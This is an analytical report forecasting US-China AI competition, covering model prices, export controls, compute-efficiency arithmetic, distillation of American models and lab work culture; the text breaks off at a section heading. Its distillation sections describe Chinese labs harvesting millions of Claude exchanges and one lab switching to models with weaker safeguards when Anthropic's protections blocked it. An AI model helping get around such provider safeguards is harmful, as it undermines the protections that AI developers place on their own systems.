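| Report on a long document: 100,000 of new input, 20,000 of output | $0.24 | $0.17 |
| Coding agent: 100,000 of new input, 2 million cached, 20,000 of output | $0.27 | $0.32 |

Models use different numbers of tokens for the same task, so one with a lower price per token can still cost more to use. CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, therefore compared the total cost of running V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini on seven tests, counting only tasks that both models solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the tests, and the results ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

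CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model that did about as well as V4 Pro on public tests without costing much more per token, which makes the comparison demanding for DeepSeek. The price gap between V4 Pro and the best American model is much bigger, but V4 Pro is also the weaker of the two. At equal ability, V4 Pro was usually somewhat cheaper, but nowhere near the ten or twenty times cheaper that some people came to expect after January 2025.

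The comparison covers only prices, so it can't show which model is cheaper to run. OpenAI's price includes whatever profit it makes on GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek may have charged close to its costs or even less, since its managers put research ahead of revenue. But V4 Pro is open-weight, so other companies can run it and undercut DeepSeek if its profit is too high. Its price is therefore a somewhat better guide to its running cost than a closed model's price would be.

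Chinese developers don't always compete on price. Moonshot, for example, did not price K3 "as a discount substitute", according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Moonshot already had too few chips to serve everyone who wanted K3, so a low price would only have added to the demand it couldn't meet.

DeepSeek raised its prices in August 2026, so CAISI's results no longer show what V4 Pro costs. If every DeepSeek price rose by 25 percent, for example, and nothing else changed, V4 Pro would range from 41 percent cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini to 76 percent more expensive, depending on the test. On the test where V4 Pro had its largest cost advantage, DeepSeek's prices would have to more than double before it stopped being cheaper. A higher price would not mean that V4 Pro had become less efficient, because the same chips would still produce the same number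 of tokens.

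## Testing whether the chip shortage caused the savings, and how much compute they replace

A popular explanation for the efficiency of Chinese models is that export controls forced developers to make do with less compute. If that is true, tighter controls could lead to even more efficient methods. Whatever caused the savings, they may also make up for some of the missing chips.

### The claim that scarcity forces invention

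Economists call this idea induced innovation. John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, firms look for inventions that use less of it. He was writing about labour, which firms replace with machines when wages rise. Applied to AI chips, his theory predicts that Chinese developers will put more of their research into saving compute than American developers do.

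Lin's remark in Beijing about designing algorithms and computing systems together rests on the same idea. In ChinaTalk's translation, he added that rich companies seem to "waste GPUs" (AI chips) on training things that turn out to be useless. According to an unconfirmed transcript published by The Low Down (2026), a newsletter on Asian technology, Liang told DeepSeek's investors that Americans "don't develop the capability" to cut costs because they don't have to.

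Hicks's theory is about the direction of research. It does not imply that a firm short of an input will overtake a firm with plenty of it, since the better-supplied firm can use the same invention. Chinese developers could therefore work much harder on efficiency than American ones and still fall further behind.

If the shortage caused the savings, they should have appeared after the controls began in October 2022 and reduced the use of whatever the controls restricted at the time. Developers who faced no restrictions should have made fewer of these savings.

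### Chinese methods compared with the restrictions

The best evidence for the claim is DeepSeek's work on slow links between chips. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek write that Nvidia slowed the H800's links "for regulatory compliance" and that they designed V3 around this limit. For example, they avoided tensor parallelism in training, a common technique that splits one matrix multiplication across several chips, which then have to exchange partial results in every layer. This wasted too much time on the H800's slow links. The engineers made this choice after the controls, and the reason they give for it is the property the controls restricted.

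V3's rule that each token may visit at most four servers is weaker evidence that the chip shortage caused the savings. The rule reduces traffic on the network between servers, but the export controls slowed the links inside them. A company with unrestricted H100s has the same slow network and much faster links inside each server, so it has at least as much reason to use the rule.

DeepSeek's compressed attention, which saves memory, came too early to be a response to US restrictions on high-bandwidth memory. DeepSeek introduced it with V2 in May 2024, and Washington didn't restrict that memory until December. The chip shortage may still have encouraged the work, since a company with too few chips is also short of memory.

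The mixture of experts, which explains most of V3's advantage over Llama, is older than the controls. Google researchers used it in language models in 2017 and built a model with 1.6 trillion parameters this way in 2021. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 17 innovations used to train V3, five of which DeepSeek developed. Barnett thinks that share may be too high, because companies tend to cite their own work.

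American developers, who faced no chip shortage, also cut costs sharply. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The cheap model at the end of that period was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B.

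There is little support for the claim that the chip shortage caused the savings in a comparison of developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates how efficiently each developer turned training compute into a high score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, after allowing for each model's release date. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient and Microsoft was 60.5 times as efficient.

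Those figures are rough. Microsoft's small Phi models learned partly from text written by larger models, and the calculation leaves out the compute those larger models used. DeepSeek's V3 would look 18 times less efficient if the calculation counted all 671 billion of its parameters instead of only the 37 billion active ones. Efficiency also varies among models from the same developer, with a 41-fold difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. One very efficient model is therefore weak evidence that its developer, or its country, is efficient in general.

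Price competition gives Chinese developers another reason to save compute. Liang reportedly said that too many Chinese companies were building the same kind of model and that prices were "already low enough for a price war". A company in that market would want to answer users cheaply even if it could buy all the chips it wanted. This motive is hard to separate from the shortage, though price competition mainly rewards savings in inference and the shortage also rewards savings in training.

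### What earlier controls did to Chinese firms

Two careful economic studies of how Chinese firms responded to earlier American restrictions reach opposite results. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined a 2007 rule that restricted exports of goods with military uses. The US government had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then dropped 18 of them. The study compared firms that had been importing the restricted products with firms that had been importing only the dropped ones, before and after the rule.

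Compared with the other group, affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent of their earlier average. Their research spending rose by 49.1 percent, their patent applications by 41.3 percent and their number of active inventors by 30.4 percent. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products filed more than four times as many related patents. This is good evidence for Hicks's theory, but it doesn't show that the firms were better off, because they may have spent part of the extra money reinventing goods they used to buy.

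*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) studies firms on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American technology. It matches each listed firm with a similar unlisted one. Listed firms' patent applications fell by 9.9 percent, or by 14 percent when adjusted for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors.

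The two results are compatible if losing an input encourages research and losing collaborators harms it. The chip controls look more like the 2007 rule, because they take away hardware but leave Chinese researchers free to read American papers and use open code. The controls are therefore likely to lead to some innovation, though neither study covers AI developers.

Jin and colleagues cover them, but with much weaker methods. They counted how often programmers copied language-model projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, around four American policy changes. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 in the group they associate with China and by 0.012 in the group they associate with the United States. They assigned copies to countries by time of day, counting those made in the first eighteen hours as Chinese. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time, so this would put Europe's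 whole working day and New York's morning in the Chinese group.

They also found that China published more papers on efficient AI, relative to the United States, after October 2022. But they compared the number of efficiency papers rather than their share of each country's AI papers. Suppose each country publishes 1,000 AI papers a quarter, 10 percent of them on efficiency. If China's total grows to 2,000 and America's to 1,200, and the shares stay at 10 percent, China will publish 80 more efficiency papers than the United States although neither country's priorities have changed.

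The shortage probably did change what some Chinese engineers worked on, most clearly in how they handled the H800's links. It explains much less of the overall savings, which draw on years of research in both countries. The shortage also limited DeepSeek, which the popular explanation leaves out. Its engineers evidently wanted to train on far more chips than they did. They designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips but used just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints", according to Zhao and colleagues.

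### How long a 20-fold deficit would last

A developer with a twentieth of its rival's chips, the ratio Liang reportedly gave for DeepSeek, needs methods 20 times as efficient to have the same effective compute. If the ratio of chips stays the same and both sides start with equally good methods, the time this takes is

years = ln 20 ÷ ln (follower's yearly efficiency gain ÷ leader's yearly efficiency gain)

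If the follower's efficiency triples every year and the leader's stays the same, a 20-fold deficit closes in ln 20 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.7 years. If both triple, the deficit never closes. If the follower's efficiency grows threefold a year and the leader's 2.5-fold, the deficit closes in ln 20 ÷ ln 1.2, or about 16 years.

Tripling each year is close to the best current estimates of how fast efficiency improves. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could account for a gain of about 2.1 times a year over the same period. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 3.2 times a year, based on the falling price of running open-weight models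 after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress raised efficiency 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5 times a year.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Years to close a 20-fold deficit if only the follower gains |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 4.0 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 times | 3.0 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.2 times | 2.6 |
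| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5 times | 2.4 |

The uncertainty is larger than the table suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates as high as 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models directly, and its highest estimate of how much capability improves each year on a fixed training budget is sixteen times its lowest. Three times a year is a reasonable central figure.

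But all these estimates describe the field as a whole, so they apply to both the American and Chinese sides of the ratio. Nobody has measured a separate rate for China. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 was 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which was released a year earlier. A developer would gain roughly that much by keeping up with the rest of the field.

The follower's lag in months still depends on how fast both sides progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute for those models grows 15-fold a year. A follower with a twentieth of the leader's compute and the same growth rate reaches the leader's present level in ln 20 ÷ ln 15 years, or about 13 months. It stays about 13 months behind as long as both keep growing at that rate.

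Chinese models are only seven to nine months behind, which at this rate would mean a roughly five- to eightfold deficit in effective compute. Chinese developers may have better methods than their rivals, put a larger share of their chips into the final training run, or save compute by learning from American models. Liang's ratio also may not apply to the companies that build China's best models. The calculation can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that a short lag doesn't require equal compute.

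A constant 20-fold deficit may also be optimistic for China. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and the follower's fourfold, the deficit grows from 20-fold to almost 50-fold in four years. The follower would then need a large efficiency advantage just to keep the lag from growing.

### Who gains more from a better method

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why general progress tends to preserve the leader's advantage. A more efficient method lets developers with less money reach a level of capability they couldn't afford before (the access effect), but it also gives every developer a better model for the same budget (the performance effect). By the time the follower can afford to match last year's best model, the leader has used the same method to build a better one.

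The leader's advantage shrinks when better performance stops being useful. For example, Pilz and colleagues note that software for reading handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s and had little left to gain. Some office work may be approaching a similar limit. Larridin, which measures how businesses use AI, says Chinese models handle about 75 percent of the engineering tasks it tracks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American models (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). Efficiency therefore helps China lead in use or cost more than it helps China produce the most advanced AI company.

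*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) is more hopeful about developers with small budgets and argues that shared progress lets them catch up in the long run. Secret methods would slow this, but would stop it only if shared progress ended altogether. The argument gives no date, so it is of limited help with a question about January 2031.

Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests that some methods favour the leader. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, by measuring how much compute each needed to reach the same result. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much at a modest level of performance and 29 times as much at a higher level, which takes more compute to reach. By extrapolation, they estimate that an early transformer reduced the compute needed about 352-fold at 2023 training budgets. Most of the other improvements they tested reduced it by less than twofold, and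 those savings did not grow with scale.

Their extrapolation implies that a developer with a twentieth of the compute gets a saving almost three times smaller from the transformer. (The saving grows by 63 percent a year while budgets grow 4.1-fold, so it scales roughly as compute to the power 0.35, and 20^0.35 is about 2.8.) Both countries already use transformers, so this does not add to the present deficit. But if both adopted a new design whose advantage over the transformer grew with compute at the same rate, a 20-fold compute deficit would be equivalent to a nearly 60-fold deficit with transformers.

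That is a long way to extrapolate from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters. Mixture of experts, the method that matters most to Chinese developers, may also be an exception, since Gundlach and colleagues assume that it cuts compute by about half at any scale.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple formula to show how extreme the effect could be: capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Suppose A is 10, the leader's T is 40 and the follower's is 2. The leader's capability is 400 and the follower's is 4. If better methods double A to 20, the leader's capability rises to 800, but the follower's stays at 4 because it lacks the compute to use them.

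The same work also suggests a counterargument in China's favour. Past methods may have favoured large budgets because their developers expected ever more compute. This explanation follows Hicks's theory, which also implies that researchers who expect to stay short of chips will look for methods that suit small budgets. The looped layers in Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which save memory but not arithmetic, may be an early example. It is too soon to say whether such methods can compete at the frontier.

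Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models to training compute and conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to it. Their figures probably overstate the growth in compute, because they treat Meta's Llama 2 70B as the best model of the first period, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. Their data also end in March 2025, so they cover little of the period in which reasoning models became common.

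### How many chips it takes to discover a method

A chip shortage would do more lasting damage if it kept Chinese researchers from discovering new methods at all. Barnett estimated the compute used in the original research behind 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations could have been developed on eight H100s. He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of new methods in China.

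Even the transformer took little compute to discover. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the original 2017 paper used 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed could do in about 28 hours. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's benefits grew more with scale than those of any other method they studied. A Chinese team could discover the transformer's successor on modest hardware, even if American companies then gained more from it.

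Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later work needed to show that a method still works in a large model. The number of operations used per innovation is also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations, or about a month of work at 40 percent of peak speed. A company with the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, roughly what DeepSeek reportedly had, could run twenty such projects at once if it used its chips for nothing else. OpenAI, with 87 times as much compute, could try far more ideas and tolerate many more failures. Finding something new may require what Lin calls waste.

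Having few chips also affects which ideas DeepSeek keeps. Zhao and colleagues test new techniques on small models first, make a few adjustments at a larger size, and then put everything into one full training run. This saves a lot of compute. But a technique that helps only at large scale would look disappointing in the first tests, and DeepSeek might drop it.

### What happens when the other side copies

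Chinese developers give away much of any advantage because they publish their methods. DeepSeek has released its code for 8-bit arithmetic and for moving data between experts, and American companies can use it on far more chips. Suppose a Chinese company doubles its efficiency and its American rivals need six months to adopt the method. A 20-fold deficit in compute would in effect fall to 10-fold for six months and then return to 20-fold. To keep it at 10-fold, the company would need another doubling every six months, on top of the progress everyone shares.

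American companies publish less. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Methods from the leading companies now spread mainly through leaks, people who change jobs, and rivals who work out the same idea independently. If both countries were equally inventive, American companies would have the better methods, because they could read what Chinese companies publish while hiding their own work.

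Keeping a discovery secret would help Chinese developers only for a while. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the step to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in training compute, though it made the models more expensive to run. A Chinese company that made a similar discovery and kept it secret could cut a 20-fold compute deficit to the equivalent of a twofold one. But DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 within months, even though OpenAI kept the details secret. American companies trying to match a Chinese discovery would have more chips to do it with.

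## Checking how much Chinese progress depends on American models

Chinese developers can also save compute by distilling stronger American models. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes this as one of China's responses to its growing compute deficit. Distillation helps a developer follow a stronger model using less compute, but does little to help it pass that model. If Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, a short lag is weaker evidence that China could lead.

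### What one model learns from another

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a stronger model (the teacher), keeps the good answers, and trains its own model (the student) to give similar ones. American companies hide their models' parameters, but Quanta Magazine explains that a student can still learn quite a bit from the answers alone. Answers that show the reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn the steps as well as the result.

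A few thousand examples can improve a particular skill in a model. In a 2024 project described in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The NovaSky lab at the University of California, Berkeley, spent less than $450 using distillation to train a reasoning model that did about as well as a much larger open-source model.

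Distillation saves the most compute when the student model is weak. Suppose a student solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, and each attempt takes 20,000 tokens. Its developer has to generate about 2 million tokens to get one correct solution to train on. A teacher model that succeeds half the time needs only about 40,000 tokens, which are generated on the American company's chips. Once the student succeeds 40 percent of the time, it needs about 50,000 tokens, so using the teacher saves very little. Distillation also doesn't help with problems the teacher can't solve.

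A distilled model can still beat its teacher at some tasks. Its developer can combine several teachers, then train the model further by letting it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. But this training takes compute, which Chinese developers are short of. Distillation also reveals little about how the teacher was built, and it doesn't supply the chips needed to serve users. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

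Chinese labs can also use American models as research assistants. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems and study new model designs, and Zhipu used it to grade training data. This kind of help could contribute to a new discovery, which could in principle help China take the lead. But American researchers have the same assistants, and sometimes stronger ones that their companies haven't released.

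### The accusations

The American companies accept that distillation has legitimate uses but object to unauthorised copying. OpenAI drew this distinction in a February 2026 memo to Congress, saying it did not let anyone use its outputs for "imitation frontier AI models", according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million in about six weeks, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

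Anthropic's September report gives much larger numbers. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
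| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The total of about 190 million exchanges could be too low, because it leaves out other American models and covers only what Anthropic detected, in some companies' cases over just a few weeks. But many exchanges may never have become training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers without telling them where the answers came from, and that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. The growth since February may reflect better detection as well as more copying. Outsiders can't check the counts, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

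In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. But OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity it observed to the first week of July, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so that campaign can have contributed little to K3, though it may have helped later models.

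The US government made the broadest accusation. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes them saying that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", wording that does not accuse Beijing of ordering them.

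The advisory alleges that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train its Kimi models. The claim about Fable 5 needs some care, because Anthropic's September report mentions only one case of distillation involving its Fable or Mythos models, apparently an attempt by Zhipu. Fable 5 also came out only about five weeks before Kimi K3, which left Moonshot little time to use it.

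The advisory also objects that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of distilled data. If DeepSeek used such data, the objection is fair, but the omitted cost may have been small. Ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each, at $10 per million tokens, would have cost $200,000. Distillation could have spared DeepSeek the much larger cost of developing a model that could give those answers.

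### The replies

Moonshot had credited K3's efficiency to its own design, data and training methods. None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to "scientific and technological self-reliance", according to Osmonbekov.

Chinese officials were more accommodating in private. A US official told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that at a July meeting in Chengdu they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

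The officials are right that distillation is a standard technique. Anthropic says that leading AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about permission, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models, which their owners released for others to use. For a forecast, the legal question matters mainly because it affects how long Chinese developers can keep learning from American models.

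### How much of the progress distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it just one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of them estimated how much distillation contributed, and both sides have an interest in the answer they gave.

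The lag gives a rough idea of the size of their disagreement. By Epoch AI's scores, the time Chinese developers took to pass an American record fell from 9.4 to 5.3 months. Distillation shortened the lag by more than two months if it caused more than half of that drop, or by about 0.8 months if it was one of five equally important factors.

Both figures could be too low, because the lag might have grown without distillation. If both sides had equally good methods, a 20-fold compute deficit would imply a lag four to six months longer than the actual seven to nine months. Distillation could account for all of that difference, but only if the deficit is 20-fold for China's best developers and nothing else helped them. One to four months seems a reasonable range for distillation's contribution.

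Anthropic's counts are some evidence against the high end. Alibaba collected more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot over the same three months, yet its Qwen 3.8 Max, released in August, scored slightly below Moonshot's K3 on Epoch's index. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, so the extra ones may have added little. Moonshot may also have chosen better questions, or learned more from other American models. But at least among companies with millions of exchanges, the amount of copied data doesn't seem to determine who builds the better model.

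Some of the progress clearly has other sources. A developer can't learn a more efficient form of attention or a better optimiser by reading Claude's answers to coding questions, and Chinese developers have published such methods in detail. These methods mostly explain why their models need less compute. Distillation could still be the source of particular skills, such as working as a coding agent.

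### Kimi K3's weak hacking scores

K3 did well on general tests but was far behind the best American models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained largely on Claude's answers would see few examples of hacking and be weak at it, even if it did well elsewhere.

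K3's weakness at hacking could have other explanations. Moonshot may have put little effort into hacking, which few of its customers need. K3 was also weak at very hard mathematics, which American companies have no comparable reason to block, and this suggests a more general weakness on the hardest problems. Anthropic's own research also complicates the argument, because it found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous hacking skills even when the copied exchanges contain little about hacking.

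Zhipu's GLM-5.3 shows how quickly a Chinese developer can overcome this weakness. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, was even weaker at hacking than K3. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the new model could build complete attacks on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could. They work at Anthropic, but they also cite a CAISI assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

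We can't tell from GLM-5.3 alone where its hacking skill came from. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to get it from Fable, gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to American models with weaker safeguards. If that account is right, GLM-5.3 supports the view that Chinese developers depend on American models. It also means that one company's safeguards can't keep a skill out of Chinese models while developers can still get it from another company's model.

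K3's scores should therefore change a forecaster's view only a little. Suppose K3 had a 70 percent chance of scoring this poorly on hacking if it learned most of its practical skills by distillation, and a 50 percent chance if it did not. A forecaster who had put the chance of heavy distillation at 50 percent should then raise it to 58 percent, which is 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.5).

### The delay of GLM-5.5

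Better evidence would come from comparing Chinese progress before and after American companies make distillation harder, which would be close to a natural experiment. Anthropic strengthened its detection when it launched Fable 5 in June and added further protection with Fable 5.1. If Chinese developers depend on answers from American models, their progress should slow after such changes.

Early reports fit that prediction. Z.ai planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but fell behind, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). One of two people who told Reuters about the delay said that tougher safeguards were partly to blame. Someone familiar with Moonshot likewise said that safeguards had slowed its work, and that the latest Google and Meta models were attractive substitutes.

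GLM-5.5 could be late for several other reasons. A training run for a model with about 3 trillion parameters can easily go wrong. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek had to delay V4 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre that uses Chinese chips, and if it is training GLM-5.5 there, it could have had the same problem. The remote access rule could push the release to early 2027 or later, but it took effect only on 19 November, so it is unlikely to have caused most of the original delay.

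The experiment also lacks a good comparison group. Z.ai should be compared with a similar Chinese developer that had never used American models, but American officials or companies have accused nearly all the leading ones of using them. The size of the effect is also unclear, because the release is only weeks late so far and the source blamed safeguards for only part of the delay.

Switching to another American model would weaken the effect further. If Google's or Meta's best model is three months behind Anthropic's, a Chinese lab that switches to it loses at most about three months of progress in the model it learns from. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that capabilities built on distillation rest on weak foundations once detection improves. Testing his claim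 properly would require all the leading American companies to have effective safeguards at the same time.

A forecaster should watch whether the lag grows while the safeguards hold, comparing lags on the day of each flagship release. K3 was four and a half months behind on its release day. A GLM-5.5 released in mid-January 2027 would be about nine months behind if it only matched GPT-5.5 Pro, and six or seven months behind if it matched Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

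A longer lag could come from the safeguards, the remote access rule that is now also in force, or both. The rule should hurt Moonshot more than Z.ai, because Moonshot rents chips abroad to train its models and Z.ai has some Chinese chips of its own. If only Moonshot slows down, lost compute is the more likely cause. If both slow down by similar amounts, and most of all in the skills that American companies protect best, dependence on American models is the better explanation. If new Chinese flagship models arrive four or five months behind despite effective safeguards, distillation probably explains little of the recent progress.

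## Judging work culture and willingness to take risks

Copying American models can help a Chinese company catch up, but to lead, it would have to try an idea that nobody has shown to work. People who explain China's AI industry by its culture often make three claims together: its developers work longer hours than Americans, they prefer problems already known to be solvable, and younger people are changing this. Each could be true without the others. Long hours would mainly help a company catch up faster. The preference for problems known to be solvable matters more to who leads, and a generational change can affect the forecast only if it happens before January 2031.

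### Working hours in China and Silicon Valley

A 996 schedule keeps people at work for 72 hours a week. Even with two hours of breaks a day, they work 60 hours, 20 more than China's standard 40-hour week. That is about 87 hours of overtime a month, while Chinese labour law allows 36.

In August 2021 the Supreme People's Court and the labour ministry confirmed that 996 breaks this law and published ten overtime disputes to guide judges and arbitrators. In one, a courier company had dismissed a new employee for refusing to work from 9 to 9, six days a week. Arbitrators ordered the company to pay 8,000 yuan, a month's wages, because an illegal schedule can't be a condition of a job. The cases mostly restated a decades-old limit that employers had been ignoring. Enforcement still depends heavily on employees who complain. In April, *Stronger legal protections, smarter time management and a cultural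 shift* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, was still calling for better protection of the right to rest.

Chinese AI companies don't publish their employees' hours, so most of the evidence is anecdotal. ByteDance stopped scheduling a six-day week every other week in 2021. Lin told the Beijing summit that he had felt his team was working too hard on Qwen3, according to ChinaTalk. In Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, Zhang Chi, who worked at the company's AI division from 2025 to 2026, describes a culture of two-hour naps. Time in the office is a poor measure of hours worked, because someone who stays from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., naps for two hours and takes an hour for each of two meals works for eight.

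DeepSeek reportedly does close to the opposite of 996. According to ChinaTalk's account of Liang's meeting with investors, its researchers rarely work overtime, and managers try to keep assigned tasks to half of working time. Researchers can spend the other half on their own projects if compute is available. *DeepSeek’s founder says his workers have no KPIs and no overtime* (2026) adds that the company sets no performance targets and has no formal hierarchy. Liang's reason is that people who are pushed too hard can't do research. He has also said that people can concentrate for only six to eight hours a day.

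This is an employer's description of his own company, and another of his remarks in the same leaked meeting makes the work sound less relaxed. Liang said half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, according to the transcript published by The Low Down. If they spend all of their assigned time on this, it takes up a quarter of the core team's working hours.

American AI companies have moved towards 996. In February 2025 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on Gemini that 60 hours a week was the most productive amount, and some San Francisco startups now warn applicants to expect 70. The 996 schedule is illegal in China but generally legal in San Francisco, because American federal law doesn't limit adults' hours and most salaried engineers have no right to overtime pay. Chinese employees work about 49 hours a week on average, by official figures, but there is little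 sign that leading Chinese AI researchers work much longer than their American competitors.

### What long hours add

The clearest study of long hours is about factory work. In *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2015), John Pencavel used records of British munitions workers in the First World War. Their output rose in proportion to their hours up to about 49 a week and more slowly after that. Those who worked 70 hours produced little more than those who worked 56.

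Research output is harder to measure than shell production. *Creativity Under the Gun* (2002), by Teresa Amabile and colleagues, drew on more than 9,000 daily diary entries from 177 people working on creative projects at American companies. On the days of greatest time pressure, people were 45 percent less likely to think creatively. But they could be creative under pressure when they were free to concentrate on one task they thought important, and some AI teams work under those conditions. The study measured time pressure, not hours worked, and people may have been less creative on busy days because they had more routine work.

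Even if every extra hour were fully productive, 996 would add less than it seems. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Moonshot has about 300 employees. If they all worked 60 hours a week instead of 40, Moonshot would gain the equivalent of 150 more employees. That would help a small company, but Moonshot could also hire more people, and the extra labor can't easily make up for a rival having 10 or 20 times as much compute. Extra hours also do little for a researcher who is waiting for chips to run an experiment.

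Long hours probably help most with work whose steps are already known, such as cleaning data, fixing software and testing small changes. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who visited most of China's leading AI labs in the spring of 2026, thinks much of what makes a language model good is this kind of careful work. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he credits Chinese researchers less for their long hours than for their willingness to do unglamorous jobs and to drop their own ideas when the model is better without them. He had heard that managers at an American lab had to pay off a top researcher to stop complaints about a rejected idea.

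### The preference for proven problems

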